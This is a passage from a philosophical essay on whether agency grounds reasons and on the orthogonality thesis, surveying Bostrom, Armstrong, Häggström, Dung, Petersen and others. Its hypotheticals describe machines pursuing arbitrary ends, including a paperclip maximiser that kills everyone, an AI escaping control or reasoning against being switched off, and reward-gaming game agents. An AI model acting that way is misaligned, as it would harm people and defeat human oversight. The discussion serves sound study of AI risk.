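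Korsgaard could reply that Caligula doesn't understand what he is committed to. But an argument that assumes less about action can establish fewer requirements on agents. Every agent plausibly must take some means to its ends and keep to a plan long enough to carry it out, and Caligula does both. To exclude him, we have to assume that action involves treating people as valuable in themselves. It is then no longer obvious that he acts in this sense, or that he would care if he didn't.

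David Enoch turns this into a general objection in a 2006 paper. Suppose Korsgaard shows that an agent must have a certain aim. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim. He still moves about, gets things done and talks to people. If Korsgaard tells him that he isn't really acting, he can ask why he should act rather than do whatever shmagents do.

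In chess, for example, trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing, so a person who moves the pieces only to make pretty patterns isn't playing chess. It doesn't follow that she has any reason to try for checkmate. She would need a reason to play chess, and the rules can't give her one.

Korsgaard's defenders answer that a person can quit chess but can't quit being an agent. When she asks whether she has reason to be an agent, she is already looking for a reason and ready to be moved by it, which is what agents do. The shmagent therefore can't ask his question without becoming an agent. Enoch replies that being unable to stop doing something is not the same as having reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards forced her to play chess for the rest of her life might still have no reason to care about winning.

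This reply is strong against the claim that agency gives us reasons, but weaker against someone who only wants to know where the demand for reasons must stop. The prisoner can say that she doesn't care about chess because she cares about other things, such as getting home. The shmagent has no similar explanation. If he gives a reason for preferring to be a shmagent, he is relying on some standard for choosing between ways of living, and we can ask why he accepts that standard.

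### Judging standards by those same standards

Yudkowsky discusses what to do when we reach the end of such questions in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), mainly using beliefs as examples. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. If asked why we expect the future to resemble the past, we can say that this expectation has usually worked, but then we are using the past to decide whether to use the past as a guide. The same happens with the rule that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, since the best account of why it works is itself fairly simple.

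Yudkowsky recommends examining our standards as critically as we can, using all the standards we have. He doesn't think we should treat any principle as beyond question, or that we can clear our minds of every assumption and start again. This method is circular, but he thinks it differs from an argument that simply assumes its conclusion, because someone who uses her whole mind to examine one of her habits of thought may find that the habit is bad.

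He also describes minds for which the procedure goes wrong. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, so their predictions nearly always fail. Asked why they stick to this method, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards means it should work next time. Their method passes its own test just as ours does. Yudkowsky accepts that he can't persuade such minds, but he sees no reason to give up his own way of thinking just because a differently built mind wouldn't share it.

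Values can pass this kind of test even more easily. If Caligula asks whether it is good to want suffering, he can judge the desire by how much suffering it will cause, and approve of it. This shows only that he still wants suffering. Piper similarly calls it redundant to justify maximising utility by its own utility. A person who checks a single value against itself is describing how she keeps it and can't claim to have justified it.

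Even so, a value can fail the test. Suppose a student decides to value only what her old teacher approved of, then remembers that the teacher disapproved of disciples. By her own standard, she should not hold that standard, so she has to change something. More often, a value fails because it fits badly with the person's other values. If someone sees that loyalty has led her to lie for a friend who cheats his employees, she has a reason to care less about loyalty, and she can explain that reason to anyone who also cares about honesty and fair pay. This is justification in an ordinary sense, and people usually justify their beliefs the same way.

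However, false beliefs lead to failed predictions. Yudkowsky described this as reality hitting back, though the strange minds he imagined refuse to learn from it. Caligula's ends need not lead to any such failure. He may get everything he predicted and wanted, and only people who value something else will object.

Parfit would say that Caligula is still wrong, because there are truths about what people have reason to want. But even if such truths exist, we have to use our own standards to judge what they are. When Parfit says that we have no reason to care less about a pain because it falls on a Tuesday, he relies on his own sense of what counts as a reason, which most of us share. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could examine his attitude just as carefully and, at least until Tuesday came, find nothing wrong with it.

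## Whether greater intelligence leads to particular final ends

The man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could become far better at predicting and planning and still ignore it, using those skills to book cheap operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final end. He describes the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Some people disagree and expect that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognize an end like the man's as mistaken and drop it.

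The word "nearly" allows for exceptions. A very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complicated end, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that such cases make the thesis literally false. He sets aside ends that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and ends too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final end.

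### Possible, likely, or unaffected by intelligence

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims: that highly intelligent agents with arbitrary final ends are possible, that people are likely to build them, and that becoming more intelligent doesn't tend to change an agent's ends. Chess programs show that the first and third claims can be true when the second is false. A programmer could easily write a strong program that plays to lose, but hardly anyone wants one, so a program picked at random almost certainly plays to win. Making a program better at chess doesn't change whether it plays to win or to lose.

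Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers often take them to have shown much more, partly because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The post adds that if machines with friendly goals are about as easy to build as any others, most machines may have such goals, because nearly all developers want that.

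*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on the modest claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. This is reason enough for designers not to assume that an intelligent system will have good ends, but it doesn't show how likely bad ends are.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work, adds a stronger claim about what is possible. Suppose aliens offered a person a fortune for every paperclip she made. She would have no special trouble working out how to make many, and she would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so it should be able to solve it just as well. The claim would be false if the agent needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that its end was pointless, and that blind spot made it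 worse at other things.

### Intelligence as skill

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. With this definition, the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If Hume is right, no belief a machine acquires will give it a new end on its own. Even if he is mistaken, and believing that killing is wrong gives any agent some motive not to kill, a machine could want paperclips so much that this motive never prevailed. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the belief, or work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

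Bostrom can also accept Parfit's claim that it is irrational to ignore pain on future Tuesdays, because the thesis is about skill, not rationality in Parfit's sense. Some philosophers prefer a "thick" definition of intelligence that includes having reasonable ends. A paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent by that definition, but as Arbital observes, the definition doesn't change what it can do. If it can build structures around stars to capture their energy, people have the same reason to worry about it whether or not they call it intelligent.

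### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong's argument for possibility begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would do about as well as any agent could at maximising whatever reward it is given. AIXI uses the same method for every reward, but no computer could run it. Armstrong then imagines asking a similar agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some end G. The agent would need impossible resources, but if it would succeed, such a machine is possible.

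This doesn't prove the thesis, because someone who thinks no such machine can exist will say that the designer would fail. Armstrong wants to show how much that person has to believe. He describes a powerful and truthful being that threatens to destroy humanity unless people design an efficient program with end G, and promises that nobody will ever run it. They have a million years and enormous resources. Anyone who thinks G can't be combined with high intelligence must expect them to fail.

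Armstrong's most persuasive example is an "oracle", a machine that accurately predicts the results of any plan. Someone could connect an oracle to a simple program that ranks plans by how many paperclips each would produce and then carries out the top one. Suppose one plan would produce 50,000 paperclips and harm nobody, while another would produce two million and kill everyone. The program would choose the second. If it ranked plans by the number of survivors instead, it would choose the first, using the same oracle. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that nobody could use one this way.

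Armstrong also argues that the superintelligent machines people build wouldn't all converge on a few ends. Designers who suspected such convergence would try to prevent it, and so would a self-improving machine that wanted to protect its present end. He finds it hard to believe that they would always fail. But a machine whose end is still vague has little to protect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that Armstrong could be right even if most such machines had similar ends, as most people do.

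### Minds that no argument would persuade

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky infers that for every argument, however convincing, some possible mind rejects it. He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits. There are up to two to the power of a trillion of these, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This suggests that even the right moral argument might not persuade every intelligent machine.

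He also describes how to build one. He starts with a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. He then imagines a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and switches the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of minds, not of arguments.

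The possibility of minds that reject every moral argument doesn't show that there are no moral truths. Some claims are true of all minds, however many are possible. For example, no mind could find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. We also can't tell from the number of possible minds which of them reason well. The grey man could just as easily interfere when a mind is about to conclude that 7 + 5 = 12, or to apply modus ponens, which would make it like Carroll's Tortoise. Nobody thinks that arithmetic is a matter of taste because such minds are possible.

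Arguments differ in how much ability a mind loses by rejecting them. A mind that never applies modus ponens will be bad at nearly everything, including making paperclips. Yudkowsky also describes a mind that draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. Another mind could start from different assumptions, follow the laws of probability correctly and arrive at 2/7, but it would lose money betting on most barrels. A mind that doesn't care whether other people suffer, however, need not make any false predictions. If such indifference really doesn't make a mind less skilled, we should expect highly skilled minds to agree about logic and about what a barrel is likely to contain, but not necessarily about ends.

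### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence as skill, but deny that it can support the usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity. That argument also needs the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think that the premise and the thesis are both true only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, and ours lets us reflect on our goals and revise them.

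Müller and Cannon argue that being very good at achieving a goal isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, since a program that knows only the board game Go is harmless however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

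Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider the idea about promises without accepting it, because intelligence also makes agents reject ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He thinks that for a machine that cares only about Go, "better" would mean "leading to more wins", so keeping a promise would be no better than breaking it if the number of wins were the same.

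But a superintelligent machine would surely know that this isn't what people mean by "better". It could agree that keeping promises is better in their sense and still not care. This explains the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The machine acts differently when it learns that someone might turn it off, because that changes its estimate of its chances of winning. Learning that promises matter doesn't change that estimate, so it has no effect unless something else in the machine responds to it. People often do have something that responds, which shows that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals, but not that every such agent must.

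### Understanding morality without being moved by it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung bases his defence of the thesis on this difference between understanding morality and being moved by it. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any human while its only goal is to make paperclips. A human "amoralist" might likewise be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. However, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a 2026 paper in experimental philosophy, reports that people infer from a machine's intelligence both that it is competent at moral questions and that it is motivated to act morally.

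Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't show that a machine that worked out the moral truth would have to care about it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists would say that the professor doesn't really judge that he ought to be kind, and only uses the words. They could say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't change what the machine does.

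A stronger view is that anything that understands what is right must be moved by it. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism" and notes that it does contradict the orthogonality thesis. Its defenders could say that the paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand right and wrong, even if it predicts exactly what people will say about them and makes no other mistakes. "Understanding" would then have to mean something a machine could lack without being any less capable.

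### What moral realism would change

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Häggström points out that realism alone would not make intelligent machines good. Intelligent agents would also have to be able to discover these truths, and discovering them would have to compel the agents to act on them. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

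In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Häggström is sceptical of the full combination but admits that it would defeat his own case, which assumes that an agent can go on wanting nothing but paperclips.

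If moral realism were true but the other claims were false, a machine that killed people to make paperclips would be doing wrong, whatever anyone thought. Designers who wanted a machine to do what is right could also be mistaken about what that is. But the paperclip maximiser would act the same as if realism were false. Its machines would break down if it ignored the fact that copper conducts electricity, but it could ignore the wrongness of killing and still make as many paperclips. Moral truths affect what an agent does only if the agent already tends to act on them.

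Designers might try to give a machine this tendency without knowing what the truths are. The machine would then be like the agent that wants to do whatever is written in the envelope, and people might not like what it found. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discusses the possibility that creating as much pleasure as possible is the right thing to do. A superintelligent machine that acted on this would have reason to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe.

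### Which ends machines would tend to have

Intelligence might push agents towards some ends more than others, even if nearly any end is possible. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that an agent that revises its ends might settle on one of a limited number of them, depending on which ends it starts with. Designers would then need to give it initial ends close to a good one.

Petersen describes how a machine might reason its way to ethics. If its end is too complex for anyone to write out, the machine has to work it out by seeking coherence, and a coherent plan requires cooperation from its future selves. But software can copy and split itself, so the machine will find no sharp distinction between its future self and a separate descendant, and will expect both to carry on its ends. It will see that its designers likewise built it to pursue their ends, and will take their intentions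 into account. A paperclip maximiser would therefore ask why people wanted paperclips, and aim for useful ones. The designers' ends are connected to other people's too, so the machine would end up seeking coherence among everybody's ends, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The lack of a sharp line between the machine and others does not imply that it would care about them all equally. There is no sharp line between warm and scalding water either, but the difference still matters to anyone getting into a bath. The machine could care a great deal about its near copies, a little about its designers and hardly at all about strangers. Knowing where an end came from is also not a reason to serve its source. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, but they still use contraception.

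Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. For example, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also exempts machines whose ends are simple enough to specify in advance.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. Unlike those agents, a paperclip maximiser would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip every time it revised its understanding of physics, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable.

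Arbital's article suggests the reply that a paperclip maximiser can do science because science will lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't need to value science for itself. Remembering what a paperclip is might also take only a trivial share of the machine's vast computing power. The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that a machine that had already defeated all its rivals would no longer face competition. The essay answers that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, but the machine could value that intelligence only as a means to paperclips.

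In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values and knowledge together from the text they learn from. He thinks they need those values to focus on what is relevant. Without them, any intelligent system would face the "frame problem" of having to search through more possibilities than any computer could handle. This may explain how models know what people care about, but it is possible to know this without sharing those concerns, as a swindler does. A capable model can also still have bad values. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries unequally.

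Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward. For example, programs that play video games sometimes become very skilled at scoring points by moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could teach a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Railton has suggested, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If he is right, machines that learn to deal well with the world will usually acquire some moral sensitivity too, although someone might still find a way to build one without it.
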